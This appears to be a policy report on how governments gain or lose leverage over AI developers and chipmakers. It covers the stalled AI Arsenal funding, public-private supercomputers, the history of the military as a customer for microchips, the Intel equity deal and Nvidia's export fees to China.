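Most of the $69 billion went to weapons. The committee provided $40.6 billion for new multiyear munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence system, and $5.7 billion for the F-35 fighter, all of which the administration had wanted to fund through reconciliation. That leaves about $13 billion, and the committee also added money for drones. Any money for the AI Arsenal would have to come from the same $69 billion, so the bill cannot contain the full $29.5 billion for it. A smaller sum might still be in the accounts that serve the whole department. But the Senate Appropriations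 Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists munitions, drones, missile defence, shipbuilding and several other areas in which the committee added money, and does not list computing.

The committee also objected to paying for lasting needs with one-time funding. It argued that manufacturers expand when they expect orders to continue, and that the Pentagon had been slow to use its money from the 2025 law, committing only half of it almost a year after the law passed. The committee was mainly concerned with munitions, but its argument applies at least as well to AI hardware, because a chip maker has little reason to favor a customer who might not return.

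As of early December, neither chamber had passed a full-year defence bill. A stopgap law funds the Pentagon until 11 December, according to VoteWiser's *Christopher Coons* page, which collects coverage of the senator. Under a stopgap, the department can't begin new programmes unless Congress makes an exception, and CSIS notes that stopgaps don't extend reconciliation money. The AI Arsenal therefore has no funds and no legislation that would clearly provide them. Coons expects Congress to finish the defence budget after 3 January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

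The request's failure supports the premise that Congress will appropriate little compared with what private investors supply, but less strongly than it might seem to. No member voted on public AI computers as such. The request failed along with funding for missiles and barracks, because of a dispute over procedure, an unpopular war and an approaching election. Spread over three years, $29.5 billion is just under $10 billion a year, about what Congress agreed to in the CHIPS and Science Act. A future majority could well approve a public computing programme of that size in an ordinary bill. Still, the episode shows that a large public offer can disappear for reasons unrelated to AI, and a company would have to consider that when deciding whether to reorganise its business around the government.

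### What the government would gain from owning computers

Ownership would be most valuable to intelligence agencies, which would rather not send their most sensitive data through a commercial provider's systems. The government can already use AI for classified work on separate computers sold by cloud companies, so the AI Arsenal's main security benefit would be that no supplier could change or withdraw the service.

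The claim about buying power is stronger for cloud providers than for chipmakers. The AI Arsenal would be a modest customer for a chipmaker, with a budget equal to about 4% of what the four largest private spenders plan to invest in 2026. Pooling orders from many agencies would still get the government a better price than buying a few chips at a time, but the government could hardly dictate what Nvidia designs or whom Nvidia supplies first. An agency with its own spare computing capacity, however, could reject a cloud provider's price or terms and keep working.

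The armed forces once had this advantage in shipbuilding. The Vinson-Trammell Act of 1934 required the Navy to build alternate warships in its own yards and capped private builders' profits at 10%. Officers who ran a shipyard knew roughly what a ship ought to cost and could, within limits, build the next one themselves. The supercomputers the Pentagon proposes to buy are comparable to the Navy's docks, but the Navy's yards also had designers and shipwrights.

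Even with its own supercomputers, the Pentagon would still need models to run on them, and the most capable ones belong to private developers. The government can license a model and keep a copy on its own machines, which would protect it if the developer later cut off access, at least until the copy fell too far behind newer models. Without such a licence, it could use an openly released model. Either option would give the military a fallback for routine work such as sorting documents or maintaining software, but not access to the newest model from a company that had refused to supply it.

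The government might train its own model. On the figures above, the AI Arsenal's hardware budget could buy a machine in the leading class, but skilled staff would be harder to get. Ordinary federal salaries stop at roughly $200,000 a year, a fraction of what leading developers pay senior researchers, and much of the knowledge needed to train a model at that scale exists only inside the companies. Contractors could supply some of the staff, but then the government would depend on a company again.

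The computers would not give officials a say over private training either. Suppose the Pentagon asked a developer to delay a model until officials had tested it. The developer trains on its own machines or on Microsoft's, so the Pentagon's data centre would not add to what it could lose by refusing. The government could gain leverage by offering developers time on its machines, which might be valuable while computing is scarce, but that would be a strange use of facilities it had built at extra expense to keep outsiders out.

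### Private supercomputers on Energy Department sites

The Energy Department has found a way to get AI supercomputers without first persuading Congress to pay for all of them. Its national laboratories have run some of the world's fastest computers for decades. They have mostly contracted with a manufacturer for each machine and given scientists time on it. In October 2025 the department announced a different arrangement with AMD, Nvidia, Oracle and other companies.

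AMD and its partners agreed to provide two machines at Oak Ridge, Lux and Discovery, with about $1 billion of public and private investment. A department official said at the time that the laboratory would host the computers, the companies would supply the machines and the capital, and the two sides would share the computing power. Lux was to start running in early 2026. Discovery, due in 2028, is closer to the older kind of laboratory purchase because the department sought it to succeed Frontier, an earlier government supercomputer at Oak Ridge.

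Nvidia and Oracle took on the larger project, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. They announced Equinox, a system with 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips that would open in the first half of 2026, and Solstice, which would have 100,000. The department again described a partnership in which industry would invest. Its scientists would use the machines for research in energy, medicine, materials and national security.

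Where the companies supply the machine and the capital, they presumably own the machine, and the government owns the site. The department contributes mostly land, a building, and a national laboratory's existing electricity supply rather than money. In return, its scientists get a share of the computing, and the company keeps the rest. Such a deal is easy for a company to accept because it gives up only part of one machine's time and gets a site with power, which is hard to find quickly elsewhere.

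These deals deliver computers sooner than the AI Arsenal has, but they give the government less control over the machines. An agency that owns a supercomputer can devote all of it to an emergency, while a partner with a share has only the rights in its contract and may have to negotiate for more capacity just when the company most wants it for itself. Like the AI Arsenal, the partnerships leave the companies free to do as they choose with their other machines.

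### What Britain buys with less

The United Kingdom, a smaller state, owns some AI supercomputers outright. Isambard-AI, which opened fully at the University of Bristol in July 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and cost the government £225 million, or about $300 million. The four American companies now invest that much in a little over three hours. Isambard-AI is part of a national network, the AI Research Resource, which offers free computing time to academic researchers and some smaller companies. The government plans to expand the network twentyfold by 2030 as part of a wider computing programme of up to £2 billion, a little more than the four companies invest in one day.

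Britain's spending on AI supercomputers funds research that its universities could not otherwise afford and gives officials a place to learn how the technology works. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, can also run experiments there without asking a developer for computing time. But the computers do not give the government the power to make OpenAI or Anthropic let the institute test a model before release. Both companies have given it early access under voluntary agreements, and neither needs the computers in Bristol.

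## How the US military lost its buying power over microchips

Private customers have already outspent the American military on microchips, or integrated circuits, which put several transistors and their connections on one piece of silicon. In the early 1960s the armed forces and the space programme bought nearly all the microchips that American companies made. By 1978 the government's share had fallen to 10%. In the 1980s the Pentagon spent about $900 million trying to regain its influence over the industry.

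### The first customer

Texas Instruments and Fairchild developed the integrated circuit in 1958 and 1959 without government money. The armed services badly wanted smaller electronics but were funding research into other designs. The Army spent $26 million on a design called the Micromodule, mainly at RCA, while the Air Force backed what it called molecular electronics. Langlois and Steinmueller (1999), in a history of the semiconductor industry, judge that every technology the services promoted failed. The services may have helped most at this stage by telling companies what the military would buy.

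Private buyers were wary of integrated circuits. IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor firm in 1960, decided against using them in its new 360 computers. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a RAND Corporation paper, credits two government decisions with getting the chips into large-scale production. In 1962 NASA chose them for the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer, and soon afterwards the Air Force chose them to guide the Minuteman II nuclear missile.

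Slomovic reproduces sales figures from a 1971 study by the economist John Tilton, who had to estimate the government's purchases for the first three years. The last column is the total minus the government's purchases.

| Year | All shipments | Government purchases | Government share | Other purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% | $0 |
| 1963 | $16 million | $15 million | 94% | $1 million |
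| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | 85% | $6 million |
| 1965 | $79 million | $57 million | 72% | $22 million |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | 53% | $70 million |
| 1967 | $228 million | $98 million | 43% | $130 million |
| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% | $197 million |

The government bought more chips every year, but by 1967 its share of purchases had fallen below half. *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery, 2011) gives a lower share for 1965, 55%, but the two series nearly agree by 1969, when Mowery's figure is 36%.

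Prices fell steeply over the same years. FedTech (2018), a trade magazine, quotes the writer Fred Kaplan's figures of $32 for a chip in 1961 and $1.25 in 1971. NASA's contractors paid $20 to $30 for each of the 200,000 circuits in the Apollo computers, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*. Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965) priced a simple Fairchild logic chip at 99 cents. These chips differed in complexity, so their prices show the trend only roughly. The average price of silicon transistors, which Fairchild made by the same process as its chips, fell every year. Langlois and Steinmueller give $11.27 for 1960, then $7.48, $4.39, $2.65, $1.46 and, in 1965, 86 cents.

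The government's own orders caused much of this. Mowery cites Tilton's estimate that production costs fell by 20% to 30% each time the industry's cumulative output doubled. If prices followed costs, a $32 chip would reach $1.25 after about nine doublings at the faster rate, or about fifteen at the slower one. The first doublings take few orders, so an early customer has a large effect on the price. As chips became cheaper, computer makers that had found them too expensive began to buy them. By helping to lower prices, military spending therefore helped end the military's dominance of the market.

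Apollo accounted for a small part of the government's spending on chips. Its 200,000 circuits, at $20 to $30 each, cost $4 million to $6 million, while the government spent about $111 million on chips from 1962 to 1965. FedTech repeats a documentary's claim that NASA was buying 60% of American production by the mid-1960s, which seems implausible unless NASA bought far more chips for other purposes. The Computer History Museum says that Minuteman II had overtaken Apollo as the largest single consumer of chips by 1965.

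### What the orders obtained

The military most wanted reliable parts, and it got them. In 1952 it found that 60% of the Navy's electronic equipment was not working properly because of faulty vacuum tubes. By 1964 the integrated circuits in the Apollo computer had run for 19 million hours with two failures. Officials paid high prices for early units, made payments as the work progressed, and gave manufacturers detailed reports on how the parts performed.

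The military also obtained production capacity, though its direct attempts to build it were less successful than its orders. In 1956 the Army committed $14 million to improving transistor production at twelve firms. It paid for the engineering, and the firms paid for equipment and factory space. Fairchild privately developed a process with military customers in view, and this process soon made most of the production lines that the military had helped fund obsolete.

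The most intrusive condition required a company selling the military a chip to find another American producer that could make an identical one, so that a single firm's troubles would not delay a missile. To comply, firms gave competitors their designs and enough manufacturing knowledge for the copies to match. Slomovic found that companies generally thought the rule helped them, even though it meant giving up a monopoly. A new firm with an untried chip could reassure customers by pointing to an established second producer, and a firm that made someone else's chip earned money while it built up a market for its own. Complying cost a company little and gave it access to almost the whole market.

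The purchases did not give the military control over what these firms sold to anyone else. Fairchild generally shunned military markets, yet it became the main supplier of chips for Apollo. Chipmakers were happy to sell to the government but, in Slomovic's account, did not want it to interfere with or regulate them. Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, had feared that the military would classify the transistor, so it did not tell the services about the device until a week before announcing it in 1948. It was able to wait because it had invented the transistor without government funding.

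The federal government did change one company's commercial plans in this period, but through an antitrust suit, which the Justice Department brought against AT&T in 1949. To settle it in 1956, AT&T agreed to confine its business to telecommunications and license its semiconductor patents to anyone at nominal rates. AT&T had already been licensing the transistor widely, and Mowery suggests that the threat of the case was one reason. The settlement kept AT&T, which had invented the transistor, out of the general market for chips, a far larger concession than the military obtained through its purchases.

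### How the influence faded

In 1960 the government bought $258 million of semiconductors of all kinds, 48% of American shipments. In 1973 it bought $201 million, only 6% of shipments, because the market had grown from $542 million to about $3.5 billion. Computer makers were already the largest group of buyers of integrated circuits by 1969, with a 44% share.

The military was also a difficult customer. It wanted chips that could withstand extreme temperatures and radiation, and it had its own strict procedures for proving their reliability. It expected manufacturers to keep supplying the same chip for the life of a weapon, long after commercial customers had switched to better ones. In 1962 chipmakers had to accept these terms because they had no other buyers. By the mid-1970s the average firm could have given up all its government business and lost about a tenth of its sales. Intel's 1971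 microprocessor, perhaps the most important chip of the period, came out of work for a calculator company, without any help from military orders.

By the end of the decade, the electronics in newly deployed weapons were ten or more years behind those on the commercial market, and the gap was growing, according to the VHSIC Program Office's *Very High Speed Integrated Circuits* (1990). Several large defence contractors had tried to solve the problem by building their own chip factories. But the officials in charge of individual weapons were reluctant to pay for chip design early in a project, and designing chips later took too long.

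### The attempt to buy it back

The Pentagon began the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme, or VHSIC, in March 1980. It paid contractors to develop chips with features 1.25 microns across, and later 0.5 microns (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre), and to install them in weapons. The Pentagon originally planned to spend slightly more than $200 million over six years, but the programme lasted ten years and cost about $918 million, according to its own final account.

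Chipmakers liked the idea at first. Aviation Week (1981) reported that they strongly supported it because the military's technical goals matched the industry's for the first time in more than a decade. This made it easier for the Pentagon to find willing companies, but it also meant paying them to move in a direction they were already going.

Once the chips existed, the Pentagon and its contractors wanted different things. The Pentagon feared that the Soviet Union would copy the chips, so it restricted exports and the publication of research. It also wanted contractors to share their methods with other defence suppliers. The contractors wanted to use the technology in commercial products and keep it from their rivals. IBM avoided sharing its VHSIC work by combining it with proprietary technology, which the Pentagon could not force it to share.

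Intel and Advanced Micro Devices refused to join the Pentagon's VHSIC programme, citing the likely security restrictions as a reason. Intel seems to have lost little by refusing. In 1988 it was about to unveil the 80486, a processor with over a million transistors and one-micron features, finer than those of the first VHSIC chips. IBM had by then made a working half-micron chip under the programme, but Intel's was meant for a mass market. VHSIC spending averaged about $92 million a year, while Texas Instruments alone sold $1.8 billion of semiconductors in 1985, so a company in that industry could easily afford to turn the Pentagon down.

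The Pentagon had trouble persuading even its own staff to use the chips, which were expensive and untried. In 1985 Congress's audit office reported that contractors were well behind schedule (GAO 1985). It advised against spending another $62.2 million on subsidies for putting the chips into weapons, but the Pentagon disagreed and Congress increased the funding. Three years later Slomovic could find only one system, the F-111D aircraft, that was receiving circuit cards with VHSIC chips.

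Mowery concludes that the programme failed to meet its objectives. The programme's final report is much more favourable. It includes an assessment by Leonard Weisberg, who had first designed VHSIC at the Pentagon and was by then a vice president of Honeywell, one of its main contractors. Weisberg estimated that advanced military chips arrived three to five years earlier than they otherwise would have, and counted over 40 military projects that were using them or planning to. He had obvious reasons to favour the programme, but contractors did demonstrate 38 different chips, and VHDL, a computer language for describing circuits developed through the programme, became an international standard.

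Both assessments could be largely right. The Pentagon got better military chips, but the industry did not go back to putting military needs first, and the influence the Pentagon gained depended on continued funding. The Advisory Group on Electron Devices (1992), which advised the Pentagon, reported that virtually all of the department's research money for silicon chips had gone to VHSIC, and that most of this support stopped when the programme ended. In 1987, chipmakers had set up Sematech, a consortium to improve their manufacturing, and the Pentagon paid half of the consortium's $200 million annual budget. Sematech's supporters argued that military orders alone could no longer sustain an American semiconductor industry. The Pentagon was now helping chipmakers with their commercial problems, hoping to keep them as suppliers.

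### The comparison with AI developers

No AI developer has depended on the government as chipmakers did in 1962. OpenAI grew with Microsoft's money and then with consumer subscriptions, while Google and Meta could pay for their models with advertising revenue. Federal agencies became customers later, when these companies already had many others. The government therefore has no history of setting specifications that AI developers organised their production around, as it had with chipmakers.

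The military's early chip purchases are weaker evidence about control than they appear, because it rarely tried to use them to control chipmakers. It wanted small, reliable parts and had no particular reason to care what Fairchild sold to makers of office equipment. If it had demanded a veto over commercial sales in 1963, when it was buying 94% of the chips, some firms might well have agreed. VHSIC is a better test because the Pentagon did ask for restrictions on commercial use, and companies with good alternatives stayed away.

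A developer that runs its model as a service can withdraw it, while a chip already in a missile keeps working even if its manufacturer disapproves of the missile. Second suppliers are also harder to arrange in AI. Fairchild's competitors could make chips that worked identically to its own, but two developers' models will answer the same question differently, so an agency that switches has to test its systems again. The Pentagon can still protect itself by buying from several developers, which is probably the most useful lesson from its chip policy of the 1960s.

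A small customer may still keep some influence if it needs a product that nobody else orders. The military's share of the chip market had shrunk to 7% when Honeywell invested about $300 million of its own money in VHSIC technology, nearly three times what the government paid it. Among other things, Honeywell became a source of chips that could survive intense radiation, for use in satellites and nuclear weapons. Few commercial customers wanted these chips, so the military could set the specifications. A company that made them could also sell its other chips as before, so it gave up little by accepting the military's terms.

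The closest AI equivalent to a radiation-hardened chip would be a model that runs on a classified network or is trained on secret intelligence. The government is the only possible customer for such a model, and could reasonably expect to decide how it is tested and who may use it. But it would probably not gain influence over other models, since Honeywell's work on radiation-hardened chips gave the Pentagon no say over Intel's processors, or even over Honeywell's other products.

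The government's need for specialised products can also disappear. By 1988 some advocates of closer ties between civilian and military industry argued that commercial chips mounted on car engines could already withstand the conditions in military specifications. If ordinary AI models become good enough at intelligence work, agencies may prefer them to specialised versions that are a year or two behind, and would then be buying the same product as everyone else.

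## What Washington obtained from Intel with money and from Nvidia with a licence

Intel turned down the Pentagon's chip programme in the 1980s and seems to have lost little by it. In August 2025, when it was in a much weaker position, it gave the US government a stake of roughly 10% in return for money it had already been awarded. The same month Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from certain sales to China. The government offered Nvidia no money, but it could forbid the sales, and Nvidia was willing to pay for permission to make them.

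### Intel's grants and their conditions

Under the CHIPS and Science Act, the Commerce Department awarded Intel $3.2 billion in September 2024 for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military, and $7.9 billion that November for its commercial factories, according to Project Blue's *US government acquires 9.9% stake in Intel* (2025). By August 2025 Intel had received about $2.2 billion of the total.

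Under the November agreement, Intel would get the money in instalments as its projects reached agreed milestones. If a project's free cash flow passed a set threshold, Intel had to give the department a share of the excess. It also had to follow certain workforce policies. It could not spend the grant on dividends or share buybacks, and it accepted limits on expanding production in some foreign countries and on joint research with some foreign organisations. Intel also had to keep at least 50.1% of its foundry business, the factories that make chips for Intel and outside customers, if it turned that business into a separate private company.

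These terms gave the department some control over where and when Intel built. The department paid in instalments, so it could stop paying if Intel fell behind. Delay was a real possibility, because Intel had already postponed opening its new Ohio factory to 2030 or later.

### Exchanging the grants for shares

The Commerce Department agreed on 22 August 2025 to pay the remaining $8.87 billion, and Intel agreed to issue up to 433.3 million shares in return. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the securities regulator, gives a separate price for each of the two batches of shares.

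| Source of the money | Amount | Shares | Price per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid factory grants | $5.695 billion | 274.6 million | $20.74 |
| Secure Enclave | $3.175 billion | 158.7 million | $20.00 |
| Total | $8.870 billion | 433.3 million | $20.47 |

Intel (2025) put the government's stake at 9.9%. Project Blue calculates that the government paid about 20% less than the market price, for shares worth about $11 billion. Intel received the full $5.695 billion on 27 August. An escrow agent holds the second batch of shares until Intel receives the Secure Enclave money. If some of that money never arrives, for any reason, the government still gets half of the corresponding shares without paying for them.

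The deal also released Intel from most of what it had promised in 2024. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August describes the changes.

| Subject | Terms of November 2024 | Terms of August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of payment | As projects reach milestones | At once |
| Projects that do well | Intel shares some of the cash | No sharing |
| Workforce policies | Intel follows the agreed policies | Intel follows the law |
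| Dividends and share buybacks | No use of grant money | No use of grant money |
| Expansion and research abroad | Restricted | Restricted |
| Changes of control | Restricted | Restricted only for prohibited or hostile foreign buyers |

The government now holds shares in place of these promises, but it can rarely vote them as it likes. The Commerce Department must support the board's candidates for director and its position on other proposals. The department can vote freely only on proposals that would break the agreement, make the agreement materially harder for Intel to carry out, or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government. The stake also does not come with a board seat, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump says US government will take 10% stake in Intel* (2025). Officials therefore cannot use the shares to replace Intel's chief executive, choose its products or decide which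 customers it serves first.

The government gained some influence over the future of Intel's foundry. Intel gave it warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, for another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. The government can use them only if Intel's ownership of the foundry falls below 51% within five years. If that happened when Intel's shares were trading at $40, the government could buy $9.6 billion of shares for $4.8 billion, largely at the expense of Intel's other shareholders. The warrants therefore discourage Intel from selling the foundry, but it could still do so if a buyer offered enough to make up for this loss.

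Officials may also have informal influence over Intel. The company warned investors that the government might become its largest shareholder, with interests different from theirs and power over the laws that affect the company. Intel thought this could deter potential partners in a merger or other large deal. But the department would find it hard to threaten Intel by selling the stake. It could not sell for the first year, and after that it can sell only through broad public offerings, so it cannot sell the whole stake to a rival or a hostile investor.

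The stake gained value at first. By the end of 2025 Intel's shares traded at about $37, which made the full 433.3 million shares worth about $16 billion. The gain belongs to taxpayers, but it did not give the Commerce Department any more say in how Intel runs its business.

### Why Intel accepted

Intel gave up shares worth about $11 billion for $8.9 billion that the government had already promised it, but the deal was better for Intel than those figures suggest, because it could not count on getting the money if it refused. Intel might have missed its milestones, or officials might have found reasons to delay payment, and suing the government could have taken years.

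Intel also needed cash. It had lost almost $19 billion in 2024, mostly because of its factories and large write-downs. In July 2025 it warned that it might stop developing its next advanced manufacturing process unless it found a major outside customer. On 18 August the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to buy $2 billion of its shares (Intel, 2025). The $5.7 billion from Washington was almost three times as much and covered about four months of Intel's planned capital spending for the year.

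Two weeks before the deal, President Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign because of his investments in Chinese companies. Tan met Trump on 11 August, and Trump stopped calling for his resignation. Nobody has shown that Tan offered the stake in return for keeping his job. But a chief executive in Tan's position would expect to suffer for refusing, so the deal doesn't clearly show what the government could have obtained with money alone. In the terms used earlier, the government made Intel's outside option worse while offering to pay the company sooner.

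As a shareholder, the government also had a financial reason to want Intel's foundry to succeed, and it could press other companies to become customers. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel and develop products with it, but did not commit to using Intel's factories. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the Trump administration had no part in the agreement.

Amazon invests $5.7 billion in about a week, so it would have little reason to issue stock at a discount to raise that much. Intel took the government's $5.7 billion because it was short of capital and customers, and even then the government ended up with fewer conditions on Intel's conduct than it had before the deal.

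### Charging Nvidia for permission to sell

A company needs a licence from the Commerce Department to export advanced AI chips to China. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the department controls exports of dual-use goods to keep them from strengthening foreign militaries. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, that it could sell in China without a licence. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence too. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter.

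The administration reversed course in the summer. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the sales to China they wanted licences for. Trump said he had asked Huang for 20%. The arrangement had no clear legal form. Officials told Nvidia they expected the money, but the government had issued no regulation requiring it when Nvidia reported its results later that month.

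The 15% deal produced almost nothing. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia sold no H20s to customers in China in the quarter to July 2025. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying them. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in November that the company had been unable to do meaningful business in China in the following quarter either (Oninvest, *Nvidia reported record revenue and beat Wall Street expectations. AI stocks rose*).

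In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China a much better chip, the H200, if the government received 25% of the proceeds. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports the account of the negotiation that Huang gave members of Congress a year later. Trump first asked for half, Huang suggested 15%, and Huang accepted Trump's final figure of 25%. Huang called the chance to compete in China "a big gift" and estimated that Nvidia had left behind a market worth about $100 billion a year.

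Nvidia's profit margins help explain why it agreed. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to October 2026, so products it sold for $100 cost it about $25 to supply. If H200s are similarly profitable and the fee is a quarter of the sale price, Nvidia keeps about $50 of each $100 in sales. It would have kept about $25 even if Trump had insisted on half. Without a licence it would get nothing, so in principle it could have paid a fee of almost 75% and still made money on the sale.

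Nvidia's limit was probably lower in practice, because it could use scarce manufacturing capacity to make chips for customers elsewhere. Trump also wanted the sales to happen, and had told Huang that he saw them as an opportunity for the United States. Both sides would have lost something if the talks had failed, although Nvidia would have lost more money.

A grant could not have given the government a similar position. Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion in that October quarter, so it earned the equivalent of Intel's $5.695 billion payment in eight days. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the same quarter. Nvidia had more cash than it could use, so the government's leverage came from controlling the company's access to a market.

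### What the 25% has brought in

The White House turned the 25% into an import tariff. Most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so a shipment to China would not normally pass through the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes two measures from January 2026 that changed this. A Commerce Department rule let officials consider licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming they would refuse, and required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips first. A presidential proclamation put a 25% tariff on imports of these chips but exempted those meant for American data centres and most other domestic uses. Nvidia therefore brings the chips to the United States for testing, pays the tariff, and sends them on to China.

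Nvidia said in February that it had a licence to export a small number of H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026). Official approvals already far exceeded sales. From December 2025 to May 2026, the department approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, nearly 580,000 of them H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The total included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. In July, however, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

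The main obstacle was now Beijing, which required its own import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that by August China had let ByteDance and Tencent take their first deliveries, but that most of the chips Washington had approved for each company had to stay outside the mainland. Chinese chipmakers had meanwhile taken much of the market.

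Nvidia's accounts give a rough upper limit for the money collected. H200 sales to China were less than 1% of its data centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026). Nvidia (2026) put that revenue at $89.0 billion, so the Chinese sales were under $890 million and a 25% charge on them would have raised less than $223 million. Tariffs on AMD's chips, or on Nvidia chips still waiting to leave the United States, would add to this. Nvidia's forecasts for the next two quarters included no data centre computing revenue from China, and Wraight's *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn* (2026) reported the latest in November.

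The government has probably collected a few hundred million dollars at most, a small fraction of the $7.1 billion a year it spends on AI research and contracts. If Nvidia sold all 580,000 approved H200s at $27,000 each, the tariff would raise about $3.9 billion. If Nvidia regained the whole $100 billion market that Huang described and paid 25% on all of it, the government would receive $25 billion a year, more than it spends on AI, but this would require China's cooperation.

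The government had more control over Nvidia before it made either deal. By refusing licences, it decided whom Nvidia could supply with its best chips, and grants are unlikely to give it that kind of control over a rich company. With the 25% arrangement, it gave up some of that control for money. It could still refuse individual buyers and attach security conditions, but it would receive revenue only if Chinese customers accepted those conditions.

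In early 2026 Kessler sent draft conditions for the H200 sales to Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel. Teter passed them to Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, gathered their edits, and presented their position on a call with several US agencies, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). Regulators often consult the companies their rules affect, and officials may have rejected the edits. But the Pentagon lists Alibaba as a Chinese military company, the kind of buyer the conditions were meant to guard against.

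### Vetoes over US Steel

The government obtained more control over US Steel than over Intel, without investing any money. Japan's Nippon Steel had agreed to buy US Steel for about $14.9 billion. The president can block a foreign takeover after a national security review, and President Biden blocked this one in January 2025. Trump allowed it in June, after the companies had signed a national security agreement and given the government a golden share, which lets its holder veto named decisions regardless of the share's financial value.

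US Steel now needs the government's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, transfer production or jobs abroad, or cut the $11 billion that Nippon promised to invest by 2028. The veto also covers some plant closures, and the government can appoint one director. In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told the company that the government would use its veto, and US Steel dropped the plan. It had intended to keep paying the plant's workers anyway, so dropping the plan may not have cost it much. Still, the threat changed the company's plans, and there is no comparable example from Intel.

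Nippon accepted because it would otherwise have lost the merger. The government had this power only because a foreign company wanted to buy an American one, but the golden share gives it a say long after the sale. Officials don't have the same power over an AI developer that grows without a foreign takeover, though the developer may need permits for its data centres. The Congressional Research Service notes that Trump has also discussed government stakes in AI companies. The government's control would depend more on the terms of such a stake than on its size. It owns almost a tenth of Intel and can block very little, while a single share gives it several vetoes at US Steel.

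### Objections and replies

The Constitution forbids taxes and duties on goods "exported from any State", and the Supreme Court has read this ban broadly, striking down taxes on the shipping documents for exported goods and on insurance for export voyages because they burdened exporting itself. A direct 15% or 25% charge on sales to China would be hard to reconcile with those decisions. *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports an account from Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Meeks said that Teter warned Nvidia that paying the government directly had no legal or constitutional basis, and that the administration devised the tariff afterwards.

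The administration says Nvidia pays a tariff on imports, which the Constitution allows. The president relied on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets him "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters could also argue that the tariff might apply to some chips for domestic use, and that chips made in the United States could go to China without it, which might encourage companies to build factories at home.

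The weakness in these replies is that the chips enter the United States only because the government requires a test there, and the exemptions are so broad that the tariff may apply only to exports. The Congressional Research Service also doubts that such a tariff adjusts imports, as Section 232 requires. The government could try to defend the payment as a fee for a service, such as the security review, but courts expect such a fee to match the service an exporter uses, and this one rises with the value of the chips.

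The tariff may also conflict with the export control law, which bans any fee "in connection with" a licence application. Opponents can argue that a tariff designed to accompany the licences is such a fee, whatever statute the president cites. Supporters can answer that the tariff and the licence are legally separate. No court seems to have ruled on what the ban covers.

A court may never rule on any of this. Nvidia is the obvious plaintiff, but if it sued and won, the government could stop granting the licences. The dependence on licences that makes Nvidia willing to pay therefore also discourages it from suing. Two Nvidia shareholders went to court in Delaware in January 2026, but they asked only to see company records. Congress could still change the law, and one bill would require congressional approval of each licence for certain chips.

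The legal objection to the Intel deal is weaker. The CHIPS Act provides for grants, loans and loan guarantees, but does not expressly let the Commerce Department take shares as payment. The department can cite the Act's permission to use "other transactions", a flexible kind of agreement. Intel warned its investors that a court, Congress or a later administration could decide that the deal was unauthorised, and that no other part of the government had promised to support it.

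Lutnick defended the Intel stake mainly as fair, arguing that taxpayers should get a return on money the Biden administration had given away. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, called it a step towards socialism, while Bernie Sanders supported it. Owning part of Intel gives the government a reason to favour the company over its competitors when buying chips or setting tariffs. Intel, which makes 76% of its sales outside the United States, worried that foreign governments might impose extra rules on a company partly owned by Washington.

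Critics of the Nvidia arrangement argue that a payment does not make a dangerous export safe. They say the government should refuse to license H200s if the chips would strengthen China's military, and has no security reason to charge if they would not. Supporters reply that the H200 is no longer Nvidia's best chip, and that American companies should compete in China rather than leave the market to Chinese ones. The fee also gives officials a reason to approve sales they would once have refused. Before the deal, their default was to refuse nearly all such applications. The department has since approved about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips that companies asked to sell, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

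## Proposals for the government to own part of OpenAI and its rivals

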